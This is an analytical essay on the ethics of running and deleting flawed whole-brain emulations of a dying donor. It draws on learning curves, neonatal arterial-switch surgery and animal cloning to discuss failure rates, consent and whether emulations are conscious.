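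Sandberg's rule permits some shutdowns. It allows for emulations whatever is allowed for humans in the same condition, and doctors may withdraw life support from someone who will never regain consciousness, or from a competent patient who refuses it. Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* lists who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing among the questions that need an answer before the technology matures. If whoever starts the run is responsible, a team needs enough money to care for a damaged emulation, as well as to pay for the run, before it begins the experiment.

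It is harder to say whether the team owed run 1 any care. Sandberg's principle of analogy applies only "absent countervailing evidence". He told Ars Technica that, for an emulated animal, internal activity that looked nothing like the real animal's would be one kind of counterevidence. Activity like an epileptic seizure might also suggest that nobody was conscious, though he found that case more worrying. Run 1's activity never resembled Ana's, but the model produced scraps of words, so some parts were presumably working.

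Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that an emulation matters as much as a human would mean the risks need to be justified, since nobody lets airlines or drinks companies expose people to dangers of that size. They are discussing Emma, who ends up far more capable than run 1. For run 1, a small chance that it was someone seems enough to justify the small cost of saving its final state, but not the cost of keeping a twitching model running for years.

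### Deleting one when another remains

Bradley and Saad rely on the ordinary judgment that destroying a person seriously wrongs her unless there is a special justification, such as self-defence. The company can't claim self-defence for deleting the early versions of Emma, which were too confused to threaten anyone. Ana's team would more likely say that deletion does no harm because a backup, the original scan or the emulation in run 3 survives.

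A backup can make destroying an emulation much less serious. Sandberg describes "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored without its memories since the last backup. Losing an afternoon this way is a bit like having a concussion. But a backup helps only if somebody restores it, since a file on a disk has no experiences. Bradley and Saad ask how often the team should make backups and what would keep anyone from eventually destroying them too.

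The best argument that deleting an emulation can be harmless involves a copy that is already running. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines Alice, a terminally ill woman of 21 whose brain is scanned just before she dies. Engineers can emulate the rest of her life many times, or emulate many different people once each. Every run of Alice is isolated from the outside world and identical in every detail, including any random numbers. On the view Kent calls replication futility, running her life again adds no value. On the weaker view, replication inferiority, it adds less value than running someone else's life would.

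Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be worse than creating a billion different people. He adds that tiny differences shouldn't matter. If one Alice briefly sees a single pixel in a slightly different shade, with no lasting effect, her life should have almost exactly the same value as a perfect copy's.

His paper is about creating lives, but someone could try to extend the argument to ending them. If a second Alice adds nothing, stopping her halfway seems to take nothing away, because the first Alice will go on to have every experience the second would have had. This is fairly persuasive if the two runs are exactly in step. If experience depends only on how a system processes information, there may even have been only one set of experiences. Others count each run separately, so two identical runs would contain two people having the same experiences.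 A forum thread, *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, cites Bostrom's argument for this view.

Replication futility, the view that repeating an experience adds nothing, is much less attractive when the experience is bad. It implies that running an hour of terror a thousand times is no worse than running it once. A team would have to be very sure of this view to justify repeating such a run.

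In any case, unlike Kent's replicas, runs 2 and 3 were very different. The emulation in run 2 was in distress and the one in run 3 was calm, which is why the team preferred run 3. The team can't discard run 2 for being so different from run 3 and then excuse the deletion by saying they are practically the same. Kent is also asking how much value the world contains, and an emulation can have a complaint about being deleted even if the world contains no less value without it. Before the scan, Ana might reasonably have been satisfied that one of two future emulations would survive, but once the emulation in run 2 is awake, it has only its own future to look forward to.

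| What remains after the deletion | What the deleted emulation loses |
|---|---|
| An identical run, exactly in step | Perhaps nothing |
| A backup from a minute earlier, which the team restarts | A minute of memories |
| A backup from ten years earlier, which the team restarts | Ten years of memories, and much of the person it had become |
| A backup that nobody ever restarts | Its whole future |
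| A different version that works better | Its whole future, unless the two count as one person |

The emulation in run 3 might offer to let the team copy it for a dangerous test and delete the copy afterwards. According to Live Science, whether this would be moral is an open question, though current views on self-experimentation rule it out. The copy would remember making the offer, but by then it would be a separate person who was about to die and could change its mind, so the team would have to ask the copy again.

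### Running many and keeping the best

So far, the team has corrected one model at a time, but engineers usually fit a model to data by trying many versions and keeping the one that fits best. If a scan left just ten settings uncertain, with three possible values each, there would be 59,049 versions of Ana to choose from. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) counts discarding imperfect emulations in this process among the main ethical issues on the way to brain emulation.

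Nobody would run every version of an emulation in full. Engineers could test many settings on small circuits and reject many whole-brain versions after a few hundredths of a second. In living people, the brain activity that accompanies consciously seeing an image usually appears a few tenths of a second after the image does. If emulations are similar, very short runs might end before anyone had experienced anything. But some faults, such as a slow slide into panic, would only show up in longer runs.

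By that stage, the team might be choosing between people. Linssen and Koene (2025) expect that one brain could give rise to several variants of an emulation, some perhaps cognitively better than others. They want ethical standards on how faithful a model should be, including a minimum set of standardised tests. Such tests could help the team compare the variants, but they wouldn't make it acceptable to delete the ones that did less well. Suppose ten variants are lucid and content, and one matches Ana's recordings slightly better than the others. Deleting the other nine would kill nine people with little wrong with them. This differs from a fertility clinic choosing one embryo and discarding others, because those embryos have never had a thought or a plan.

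Bradley and Saad argue that the good life of the emulation a team keeps does not make up for what the team did to the others, just as giving a stranger a generous present does not repair a theft. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Sandberg as saying that "we don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses".

### Ending a run in severe distress

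People usually defend euthanasia when nothing else will relieve the suffering. Pausing an emulation stops its suffering, so the team should pause any emulation that appears to be in severe distress, without first deciding whether deletion would be justified. Noticing the suffering may be harder than stopping it. Chomanski describes the worry that researchers might create enormous suffering, fail to recognise it and so never stop it.

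Once a flawed emulation is paused, there is much less reason to delete it, because it feels no further pain while it waits and a repair may become possible in thirty years. Deletion could still be right if the emulation had asked for it, or if every attempt at repair had returned it to the same agony. Somebody else might also run the file. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that people could copy emulations illicitly without anyone detecting it. A sadist who stole the file could wake the emulation into agony again, so a team that could not keep it secure might do better to destroy it.

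Bradley and Saad accept that continuing to exist could be worse for an emulation than being destroyed. They add that this defence can't clear the company of every charge, because it depends on other harms the company has inflicted. Even if deleting run 2 was the kindest option left, the team would still be accountable for having started it.

The emulation should make the decision if it can. The one in run 2 said that something was wrong, which is not a request to die. The team could resume it for a few minutes with its fear partly blocked, explain the situation and ask what it wanted. The blocking might influence its answer, but so would terror. Doctors also try to control a patient's pain before discussing whether to stop treatment. The io9 article proposes that conscious emulations should have a right not to be shut down against their will. If the emulation in run 2 said it wanted to wait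 for a repair, the team should keep it stored, even if a repair is very unlikely.

If the emulation could not give a clear answer, Ana's written instructions would be the next best guide. She might have asked the team not to keep waking her in distress, a kind of refusal that advance directives usually record. Her request would count for less if the emulation had little of her memory or character. An independent person who knew what Ana cared about would then have to judge what was best for the emulation as it was now. The team should not decide, because deleting a failed run would save it money and remove a witness who could embarrass it, while continuing the run would produce data.

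Run 1 left no wishes to consult, and its activity was too unlike Ana's for anyone to interpret with confidence. If the team saved its final state, they don't have to guess now whether Run 1 was suffering, because they can keep the file until someone knows how to tell.

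## Whether failures would become rarer with practice

If someone works out what went wrong in run 1, the saved file might help the team avoid the same fault in other people's emulations. Emulation teams would probably improve with practice, as people do at most difficult techniques. But the number of failures can keep rising while the failure rate falls, and the rate can seem to fall only because some failures go unnoticed. A failure here is a run that produces a flawed emulation, as run 2 did. A run that produces only noise wastes money but doesn't count as a failure.

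### How a team could learn

Mistakes are safest when made on systems too simple to suffer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, describes a plan to find the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, emulate it and check that the memory is still there. The set might be a slice of tissue or a tiny organism. The group would find out why the emulation fell short, correct it and move on to a more complex system. The other participants voted the plan the second most promising project, which earned it $2,000.

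Another project at the workshop used artificial neural networks. Researchers can leave out some of the information about a network, as an imperfect scan would, and try to recover what the network did. They can check their answer exactly because they still have the original, which a team that had sliced up Ana's brain would not.

Better scans would prevent some faults. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the example of a fly larva's brain, where people checking the software's tracing found signs that it had missed some synapses. If synapses store memories, gaps like these could leave an emulation with amnesia. If a human brain has 300 trillion synapses and the software misses one in 10,000, it would miss 30 billion, which would matter most if the gaps were systematic. Running the software for longer finds more of them,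 but each extra hour finds fewer than the last.

Teams could also learn from one another, as surgeons already do. Hasan, Hamilton and Pozzi (2000), three children's heart surgeons, write that training courses, practice on cadavers and help from experts can shorten the learning period for a new operation. Shared records also help if they are complete. Barron (2023), in *The Arterial Switch in the Modern Era*, praises the United Kingdom's audit of surgery for congenital heart disease because hospitals have to report every operation. Many other registries are voluntary, so their results may look better than ordinary practice. An emulation company would have even more reason than a hospital to hide its failures.

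Explaining each failure is more useful than just listing them. The medical article *Facing up to surgical deaths* recommends investigating how and why every failure happened, including those where nobody made a mistake. An emulation team could do this unusually well, because it could record every simulated neuron and replay the minutes before the failure. But a replay might create the same distress again, so the team would do better to study the recording.

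### Testing an emulation's fidelity

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match the donor's. They propose giving both the same set of tests and comparing the results. The emulation should match the donor's low scores as well as the high ones, so if Ana was dyslexic, her emulation should be dyslexic too.

Some of the tests measure only how often the simulated neurons fire, how the gaps between firings vary, which neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can reveal errors in the simulation itself. A computer advances a brain model in short time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons can start firing in sync when real ones would not. This false synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, but halving their length typically doubles the computing required.

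Other tests need someone to take them. The N-back task tests working memory by having a person watch a series of letters and respond when the current one matches the letter a fixed number of places back. The Stroop test tests control of attention by asking her to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. Linssen and Koene also list tests of planning, language, movement and social understanding, as well as questions about the donor's memories and field of expertise.

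The order of testing matters ethically because a team could test the network's activity in runs that were perhaps too short for anyone to be conscious, but could give the Stroop test only to an emulation that was already awake. The mental tests therefore help protect later emulations more than the one that takes them.

Even a full set of tests could miss several kinds of fault. Linssen and Koene point out that errors in modelling the brain's metabolism or blood supply might have little visible effect on behaviour unless someone designed a test for them. They also think cheap, low-fidelity emulations might develop mental disorders not found in nature, and a questionnaire written for human depression or anxiety might not detect those. Normal scores would not rule out distress either, since people in pain can often still name colours and remember letters.

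Small losses of memory would be easy to overlook. If the emulation has lost 2% of Ana's memories at random and the team asks it about 50 events from her life, there is a 36% chance it will remember all 50. The team also has to know the right answers, so the test can't cover anything Ana never told anyone.

Becoming an emulation would probably change someone's personality and goals even if the model were perfect, so Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests straight after the upload. But early tests can't reveal a fault that builds up over months, and by the time it shows, it may be hard to tell from an understandable reaction to losing one's body.

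Researchers have not agreed on which tests are essential or what scores would be good enough. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. Researchers could partly address this by rerunning the same model with a shorter time step or more precise numbers and comparing the results, which would show whether the original settings were too crude. But this would mean starting another emulation, which might be another person.

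### An invented learning curve

Suppose the chance that run *n* fails is 0.5/√*n*. The formula is invented, but its shape is plausible, with fast progress at first and slower progress later. The expected number of failures after *N* runs is the sum of these chances, roughly √*N* − 0.7.

| Run | Chance that this run fails | Expected failures so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5% | 9 |
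| 1,000 | 1.6% | 31 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 99 |

The ten-thousandth emulation is a hundred times less likely to fail than the first, but there are about 99 failures by then. About 90 of them happen after run 100, when the technique might already seem to work. Each further halving of the failure rate takes four times as many runs in total, so going from 0.5% to 0.25% would take 30,000 more runs and produce about 100 more failures.

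The total number of failures depends heavily on how fast people learn. If the chance of failure on the *n*th run were 0.5/*n*, there would be about three failures in the first 100 runs and five in the first 10,000. If it were 0.5/*n*², the expected total would never reach one, however many runs there were. For curves of this type, the total levels off only if the chance of failure falls faster than 1/*n*. Otherwise it keeps growing as long as people keep starting emulations, and they would probably start more as the technique became safer.

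The same model can be used to estimate how many more failures secrecy would cause. If ten companies each carried out 1,000 runs and learned only from their own, they would expect about 309 failures in total, compared with 99 if they shared everything and learned as one team.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a team has carried out 30 runs without a failure. If each run independently has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 9.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. This is an upper limit, not a best guess, but a donor would want to know it. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

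The calculation also assumes that the team would notice every failure. If it noticed only half, 30 apparently clean runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 19%.

### Heart surgery on newborn babies

Surgeons have had to learn a dangerous procedure on patients who could not consent. Some babies are born with transposition of the great arteries, in which the aorta and the main artery to the lungs arise from the wrong sides of the heart. Most of these babies die without treatment. In the arterial switch operation, which came into use in the late 1970s, the surgeon cuts and swaps the two arteries and moves the tiny coronary arteries that feed the heart.

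*Performance monitoring of the arterial switch operation* (Jensen, Ntsinjana and colleagues, 2015) covers all 606 such operations at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London between 1983 and 2012. The table combines its figures with percentages from a 2014 Newswise press release about the same research, *very low 30 day mortality can give false sense of complacency*.

| Period | Died within 30 days | Died between 30 and 90 days |
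|---|---|---|
| 1983–1992 | 23% (29 babies) | 3% (4) |
| 1993–2002 | 6% (14) | 3% (8) |
| 2003–2012 | 1% (3) | 2% (6) |

Deaths in the first month fell about twentyfold. The model's invented curve would fall less than fourfold over the same number of operations, so real learning can be much faster than in the model. Besides surgeons' practice, improvements in intensive care and life support over the same thirty years also helped reduce deaths.

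Deaths in the next two months hardly changed. Jensen told Newswise that hospitals can now keep very sick babies alive for longer, so the usual 30-day figure may give false reassurance. The two columns together still show a large improvement, from about 26% to about 4%, but most of it was in the 30-day figure, which hospitals normally watched.

One surgeon's results at the same hospital were much less smooth. *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (de Leval, Francois and colleagues, 1994) examined 104 switches that de Leval performed on newborns between 1987 and 1993. One of the first 52 babies died, but then seven of the next 16 did. He visited a more successful hospital twice during this period and finally retrained by copying every detail of another surgeon's procedure. One of the remaining 36 babies died.

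Chance alone probably doesn't explain the deaths. de Leval and colleagues calculate that if the true death rate had been 10%, the probability of seven deaths in 16 operations would have been 0.0004. This somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because they chose those 16 operations after seeing where the deaths fell. Even so, a surgeon with an excellent record and constant practice seems to have got worse. The researchers could explain only about half of the extra risk. Part of the extra risk may have come from the attempt to improve, since after the visits the surgeon made less use of a drug that later appeared to have protected his patients.

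His early record had also looked better than it was. De Leval and colleagues later counted near misses, meaning babies who had to go back on the heart-lung machine after coming off it. They applied a method from factory quality control that keeps a running total of failures and gives a warning when the total is higher than chance would easily explain. The first warning would have come at patient 59 if only deaths were counted, but at patient 49, before the run of deaths began, if near misses were included.

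Even the current risk was hard to state. De Leval and colleagues note that the surgeon could truthfully have told the parents of patient 65 that four of his last ten patients had died (40%), or six of his last 64 (9.4%).

Not every hospital learned from the others. The Bristol Inquiry investigated children's heart surgery at a hospital where deaths did not fall as they did elsewhere. In hospital records from 1991 to March 1995, the death rate for a group of operations that were mostly switch operations was 58% in Bristol, compared with 10% at eleven other centres. In figures that hospitals submitted to a surgical register for 1988 to 1995, the rates were 19% and 13%. The periods differ, but the large discrepancy between the two sources also suggests that at least one set of records was poor. Bristol later improved. *Paediatric cardiac surgical mortality in England after Bristol*, by Aylin,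 Bottle and colleagues, reports that the death rate there among babies under one after open heart surgery fell from 29% in 1991–95 to 3% in 1999–2002.

These results are good evidence that people can make a complicated procedure much safer, but that they may not do so unless someone checks the outcomes. The comparison with emulation has an important weakness, because surgeons could easily tell when a baby had died, whereas an emulation team might not recognise the damage and distress it had to count.

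### Cloning since Dolly

Animal cloning is a closer comparison in some ways, because it also tries to start a living creature by copying part of another. Researchers replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell, then transfer the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. These attempts often fail, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

The best-known success was Dolly the sheep in 1996. Novak, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, point out that the success rate can be given as 0.36%, counting one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, or 3.4%, counting one lamb from the 29 embryos transferred to surrogates. When others later repeated the technique, 13% of attempts led to a live birth, and newer treatments raised this to 20%.

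Novak and colleagues also give the best recent results in three other animals, measured in births per embryo transferred.

| Animal | Before the newer treatments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1–3% | 23.5% |
| Cattle | 7% | 23.6% |
| Pig | 0.3% | 2.07% |

After about thirty years of practice since Dolly, most cloning attempts still fail. Some advocates of cloning more endangered animals for conservation have reason to emphasise progress, but they acknowledge that published success rates still average no more than 1–3%.

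Much of the improvement came from learning why embryos failed. An adult cell's genes carry chemical marks that suit its old function, and the egg has to reset them. *Strategies to Improve the Efficiency of Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2022) describes experiments with trichostatin A, a drug that helps reset these marks. In one, 11 mice were born from 170 treated embryos, compared with one from 297 untreated embryos. In another, which used a higher dose for a shorter time, the drug raised the birth rate only from 0.8% to 2.8%. The review found major gains mainly in mice, and only a few in pigs, cattle, monkeys and goats.

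The success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* (2013) covers 18,649 cloned embryos that researchers transferred to 193 sows. The sows gave birth to 318 piglets, of which 243 were alive and 97 were healthy. About a hundred died soon after birth, and thirty had oversized tongues. Of the embryos transferred, 1.7% led to a birth, but only 0.5% led to a healthy piglet. An emulation company could similarly overstate its success rate by counting every lucid emulation as a success.

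Most failed clones die as embryos, long before they could feel anything, so a 98% failure rate is much less troubling in cloning than it would be in emulation. The piglets born weak or malformed, which outnumbered the healthy ones, are a better comparison for flawed emulations. Clones that survive the first weeks usually do well, according to Novak and colleagues, and four sheep from the same cell line as Dolly lived to old age. Nobody knows whether an emulation that survived its first weeks would also do well.

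### Failures that practice might not reduce

A team can't learn from suffering that it doesn't notice, and its records might overstate its progress. Suppose in a company's first 100 runs, 20 emulations fail visibly and 10 suffer unnoticed. The engineers correct the visible faults, and in the next 100 runs only two fail visibly, but another 10 suffer unnoticed. The recorded failure rate has fallen by 90%, but the real rate has fallen by only 60%, from 30% to 12%. The heart surgery figures show a mild version of this, since deaths fell most in the period that hospitals monitored.

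Emulation has the advantage that a team could keep full recordings of its runs, including the apparently successful ones, and re-examine them whenever neuroscientists learned more about which activity goes with pain or fear. The team could then find failures it had missed, helped by whatever emulations could say about themselves. The discovery would come too late for the recorded emulations, and the method depends on pain looking much the same in an emulation as in a biological brain.

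Moving from animals to humans might bring new kinds of failure too. A mouse emulation could have a faulty stress response, but a human emulation could also be distressed by doubts about whether it was really the person it remembered being. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and many errors might appear only at that larger scale. The cloning results are also discouraging, because methods that worked well in mice helped much less in pigs.

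Animal work would still be worth doing, because human and animal emulations would use much the same scanning, tracing and simulation software, and a bug that garbled a mouse's synapses would probably garble a person's. Experiments on monkeys might reveal some faults that experiments on mice could not, though they would put more sophisticated minds at risk. Animal tests would be most likely to miss faults that involve language, self-awareness and memories of a human life, and the first human run would be the first chance to find those.

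Lessons from one person's brain may not carry over to another's. In cloning, the choice of donor cells can make a large difference. Novak and colleagues describe an attempt to clone gaur, a species of wild cattle, in which success ranged from 0% to 11% across two cell lines and two treatments. In heart surgery, de Leval and colleagues found that babies with one unusual arrangement of the coronary arteries had about four times the risk of death or a near miss. These babies still seemed to face some extra risk after the surgeon retrained.

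The surgeons did at least learn which babies were at higher risk, and emulation teams could learn which donors were if they recorded how each brain differed. They could also reuse general rules, such as how the size of a synapse relates to its strength. They would have to work out other settings for each person, especially if age, illness or medication had altered the brain's chemistry.

This affects how teams should count their experience. Once run 3 works, the team could start Ana's model from the same state another 29 times and probably get 30 good runs in total, but they would all depend on the same scan and the same corrections. As evidence about the next donor, those runs are closer to one success than to thirty, and one success cannot rule out a failure rate of 95%.

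## Whether later participants would be better informed

Even if teams learned to make emulations reliably, later participants would not necessarily be better informed. Suppose one company tells its donors that 30% of its emulations have gone badly wrong, describes the faults and answers questions. A later company has cut the rate to 1% but tells its donors that nothing can go wrong. The later donors are less well informed, even though they face a much smaller risk.

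More runs would fill some of the blanks in Ana's consent form much better than others.

| Blank on the form | Would more runs fill it? |
|---|---|
| How often it works | Yes, for donors similar to the earlier ones |
| What a failed run feels like | Partly, if emulations feel anything and can describe it |
| The chance that the donor survives | No, though runs could show how much of her memory and character carries over |
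| Who can stop the experiment, and what the company earns | The team can fill these in before the first run |

The success rate is the easiest gap to fill. Linssen and Koene intend their fidelity tests partly to inform personal decisions like this one. If 20 of 1,000 earlier donors had ended up with flawed emulations, the team could tell the next donor that 2% of emulations had been flawed, with a margin of error from about 1.3% to 3.1%. She would still need to ask how similar she was to those donors and how hard the team had looked for failures. But unlike Ana, she could be about as well informed as someone deciding whether to have a heart operation.

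### What earlier emulations could describe

Later donors could talk to an earlier emulation, which Ana couldn't do. Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone probably won't settle whether software can suffer: "We have to build these systems." Researchers could then ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain.

A faithful emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, so a donor would learn little from its answer to the first question. Its other answers could be more useful, because it would be describing things that never happened to the person it came from. If several emulations said that their hands felt numb, and the recordings showed that their models sent too few touch signals, a donor could reasonably expect the same numbness. The team could then complete item 4 with something like "If emulations are conscious, the most common fault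 feels like a high fever."

The worst runs would add the least to this description, because some emulations may be unable to express their wishes, as Sandberg warned in the talk that io9 covered. The team might later repair such an emulation and ask what it had been through, if the repair left its memories intact.

Further runs might also show whether we can drop the "if" in that sentence. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that living tissue processes information in ways no computer can, and that consciousness depends on this. For example, the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, whereas a computer rounds every number, and in a chaotic system tiny rounding errors soon grow large. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that weather is chaotic too, yet computers can model how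 hurricanes form and move. An emulation might likewise diverge from what Ana would have done at each moment and still capture whatever matters for consciousness. But if some biological process did matter, researchers could look for it by checking whether people's conscious experience changes when the process does.

The other claim is that living tissue matters in itself for consciousness, even if a computer could do all the same processing. If so, an unconscious emulation would pass every test that a conscious person passes. Klatzmann and Doerig call this view "scientifically inert" because every test of consciousness relies on what people report or how they behave, but they accept that it could be true. This is a problem for a donor, who wants to know whether she will feel anything, however hard the question is to study.

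Better measuring instruments may not help. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper says that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to justify trusting any measurement of it, and that even one that was might not apply to machines.

One reply is that people's reports about themselves have the same weakness. Shanahan (2015) makes this argument against integrated information theory in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*. The theory equates consciousness with a property of causal structure, but nobody examines the causal structure of their own brain before saying they are conscious. A person and a digital copy of that person would say so as a result of matching chains of cause and effect, and that property would play no part in either chain. If this makes the copy's report worthless,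 it seems to make the person's worthless too. But people have a further reason to believe one another, because each knows that at least one human is conscious and that other humans have the same kind of brain. That reason is weaker for an emulation, and how much weaker depends on whether the brain's material matters to consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

According to *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014), Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, asked why anyone should think that a simulation claiming to be conscious was deliberately lying. But the claim could be false even if the simulation wasn't lying.

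### Gradual replacement and the way back

People who still had most of their own brains might be more convincing witnesses. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers used electrodes to stimulate the visual part of the brain. Later patients might have whole visual areas replaced by implants and say that everything looked the same as before. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few will seriously doubt that such people are conscious. Doubting it would come to seem like doubting the consciousness of people of another ethnicity.

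That is a prediction about what people would believe. Chalmers's chip-replacement argument already assumes that the patients will say they feel the same, so a thousand real patients saying it would add little to the argument. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* disputes that this argument can rule out an unconscious system organised just like a conscious brain.

Complaints would be more informative. If patients kept saying that colours had faded even though the chips seemed to be sending the right signals, engineers would have strong evidence that they had left something out.

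In *Creating Conscious Machines*, the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe (2024) proposes connecting an artificial brain to one's own and "seeing for ourselves" rather than relying on anyone's report. His laboratory at the University of Tokyo plans to replace one half of a person's brain with a machine, joined to the other half through the nerve fibres that normally link them. If the person then sees the part of the scene that the machine handles, the laboratory thinks we must conclude that the machine has visual experience.

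A sceptic could answer that the biological half does all the seeing and the machine only supplies signals, as an eye does. Watanabe would reply that each half of a normal brain supports its own visual experience, and neither is subordinate. Surgeons sometimes cut the connection between the halves to treat severe epilepsy, and after the more extensive operations the two halves do seem to become conscious separately. Even so, the test could at best convince the person who took it, because everyone else would have only that person's word. Ana could take it herself, but she would have to undergo drastic brain surgery while dying, and the machine half would not be an emulation of her.

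Someone who had been an emulation and then returned to a biological brain might still not know whether the emulation had felt anything. Shanahan imagines a computer that takes over the work of a man's neurons, then updates his brain to match what happened in the meantime and returns control to it. While the computer is in control, somebody tortures him. Afterwards he remembers the torture and complains. If he believes that a simulated brain feels nothing, he can say that the memory is false, though horrible to have.

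Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory wiped before the switch back. His own theory implies that he should accept, since he would feel no pain and remember none. Shanahan bets that nobody would agree, and he is probably right. But a refusal shows only that people are unsure, since someone who thought there was a 5% chance the torture would hurt could sensibly turn the money down.

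A volunteer who had made this return journey could tell a donor much about what an emulation remembers. But the memory would be the same whether or not anyone had felt anything at the time, so it would not settle whether emulations are conscious. Ana could not make the journey anyway, because the scan destroys the brain she would return to.

### Whether the donor survived

A good emulation of Ana would say that it was Ana, because it would remember being her, and no brain recording could show whether it was right. Kent treats whether an emulation is the original person as a separate question from whether it is conscious, so even a reliable test of consciousness would leave item 5 blank.

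Asking many emulations would mostly reveal what their donors had believed. The practitioner who told McKenzie and colleagues that an enthusiast's emulation would stay enthusiastic also expected the emulation of someone with philosophical doubts to be distressed when it learned what it was, unless the donor had "made prior peace" with the possibility.

Emulations that changed their minds would be more interesting. Suppose a donor was sure that she would die in the scan and agreed only to help science. A year later, her emulation is equally sure that it is her. It may have found a good argument, but it also has a strong motive to believe this, because otherwise the childhood and marriage it remembers happened to somebody else.

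Later donors could be more confident without being better informed. Chalmers expects that if people upload gradually, most observers will come to see it as survival, and the belief that it secretly kills people will seem "faintly ridiculous". A donor in such a society might not think to ask whether she would survive. She might also draw confidence from cases unlike her own. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* argues for optimism about gradual uploading specifically, partly because of how a person's earlier states cause the later ones. If that is right, the experience of people whose brains were replaced bit by bit would give little reason for confidence to a donor whose brain was going to be sliced.

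Experience could still improve item 5. The team might write, "Our emulations remember 97% of what their donors remembered in the same tests. We can't tell you whether yours would be you." That would help a donor who thinks surviving means keeping her memories and character, but would mean little to one who thinks it requires her brain.

Philosophers might eventually do better than this. In his master's thesis, *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, Brown (2024) accepts that consciousness seems impossible to observe from outside, but argues that the right theories of mind and identity would give people reason to expect to survive. If he is right, the first donor can already use his argument, and nobody has to go through a failed run to discover it.

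### Meeting every trial for the first time

A new donor can at least read the results of earlier experiments before she decides. An emulation restarted from an old scan wakes up without that information, because nothing the team learns from Ana's first run is added to her scan. If the team has already watched 999 runs of her model, the thousandth emulation may be much safer than the first was, but it will still remember reading that nobody had ever done this to a human being.

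Human volunteers usually learn along with the researchers. Someone having her fifth MRI scan knows how loud it is, how long it lasts and whether she can stand it. An emulation loses that kind of knowledge each time it is reset.

It also gives the team an unusual power over consent. Suppose each way of wording a request has an independent 10% chance of getting the emulation to agree to an unpleasant test. If the team tries up to twenty wordings and resets the emulation after each refusal, it has an 88% chance of getting a yes. If the software has no random variation, the team can then repeat the successful wording from the same starting state and get a yes every time. The emulation would remember only one request and would think it had decided freely. A thousand agreements obtained this way would be no better than one, and the erased refusals would cast doubt on even that one.

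An honest team could inform an emulation unusually well by showing it a recording of an earlier run of the same emulation. The earlier run would have had the same memories and temperament as the emulation it was advising, unlike the parents whose advice L. A. Paul doubts. If it said that the test was frightening for a minute and then fine, the next emulation would have better testimony than any human volunteer gets.

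The team could also explain everything to one emulation, save its state afterwards and start later trials from that state. Each trial would then begin with somebody who already understood it. The team would have to update the saved state regularly, because an emulation saved after ten trials would know nothing about the next ninety.

Some experiments work only on people who don't know what is coming. For example, a team studying how someone reacts on first learning that she has no biological body could not tell her beforehand. It could repeat the experiment as often as it liked by resetting her to the moment before she knew. A human participant in a study like this can hear the truth afterwards and object, but an emulation who is reset before the team explains has no memory of the experiment and so cannot object to it.

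### Volunteering with a backup

Sandberg asks whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment if the team will then delete the suffering version and restore a backup. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, but he told Live Science that views about how much suffering and risk is unacceptable have changed over time.

Scientists have taken serious risks with their own bodies before. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria he suspected of causing stomach ulcers. He became ill and recovered. He understood the risk as well as anyone did, he could get treatment, and he remembered the illness when he decided what to do next.

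An emulation could match him in the first two respects. Suppose it makes a backup in the morning, undergoes a painful test at noon and can stop the test whenever it likes. In the evening, the team restores the backup. The emulation that suffered at noon is the same one that volunteered that morning, so its consent is much better than that of a copy volunteered by its original. It has no lasting injury, and it may have spared someone else.

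An emulation restored from a backup after each test would not remember the pain, so it would be as willing the next day as it was before, and for the same reasons. After a month of daily tests, it could have gone through thirty and still be no better informed than it was before the first. Recordings would help, but watching oneself in pain is different from remembering it. It would be better to let the emulation keep its memory of the first test until it had decided whether to do more. If it refused, the team should not restore the backup and ask that copy instead.

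A lethal test raises a further difficulty, because the volunteer has to believe that the restored emulation will be the same person. Experience could not settle this. Every restored emulation would report that it had come through safely and lost only a few hours, whether or not the one in the test had died. Even ten thousand successful restorations would therefore give the next volunteer no evidence about whether it would survive. An emulation that had thought about this and regarded the missing hours as a kind of blackout might still reasonably volunteer, but it would be acting on a philosophical opinion.

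### Briefing the donor before the scan

Every run starts with what Ana knew when she died, so the team could try to inform all the emulations at once by preparing her. It could tell her that she might wake up in a simulated room, that this might be the first run or the thousandth, and that a particular movement of her left hand would stop the run. She could practise the movement until it was automatic. She could also think about whether she would regard the emulation as herself, and perhaps make the "prior peace" that the practitioner had in mind. This would be worth doing because an emulation that understood where it was would probably be less frightened and could ask to stop much sooner.

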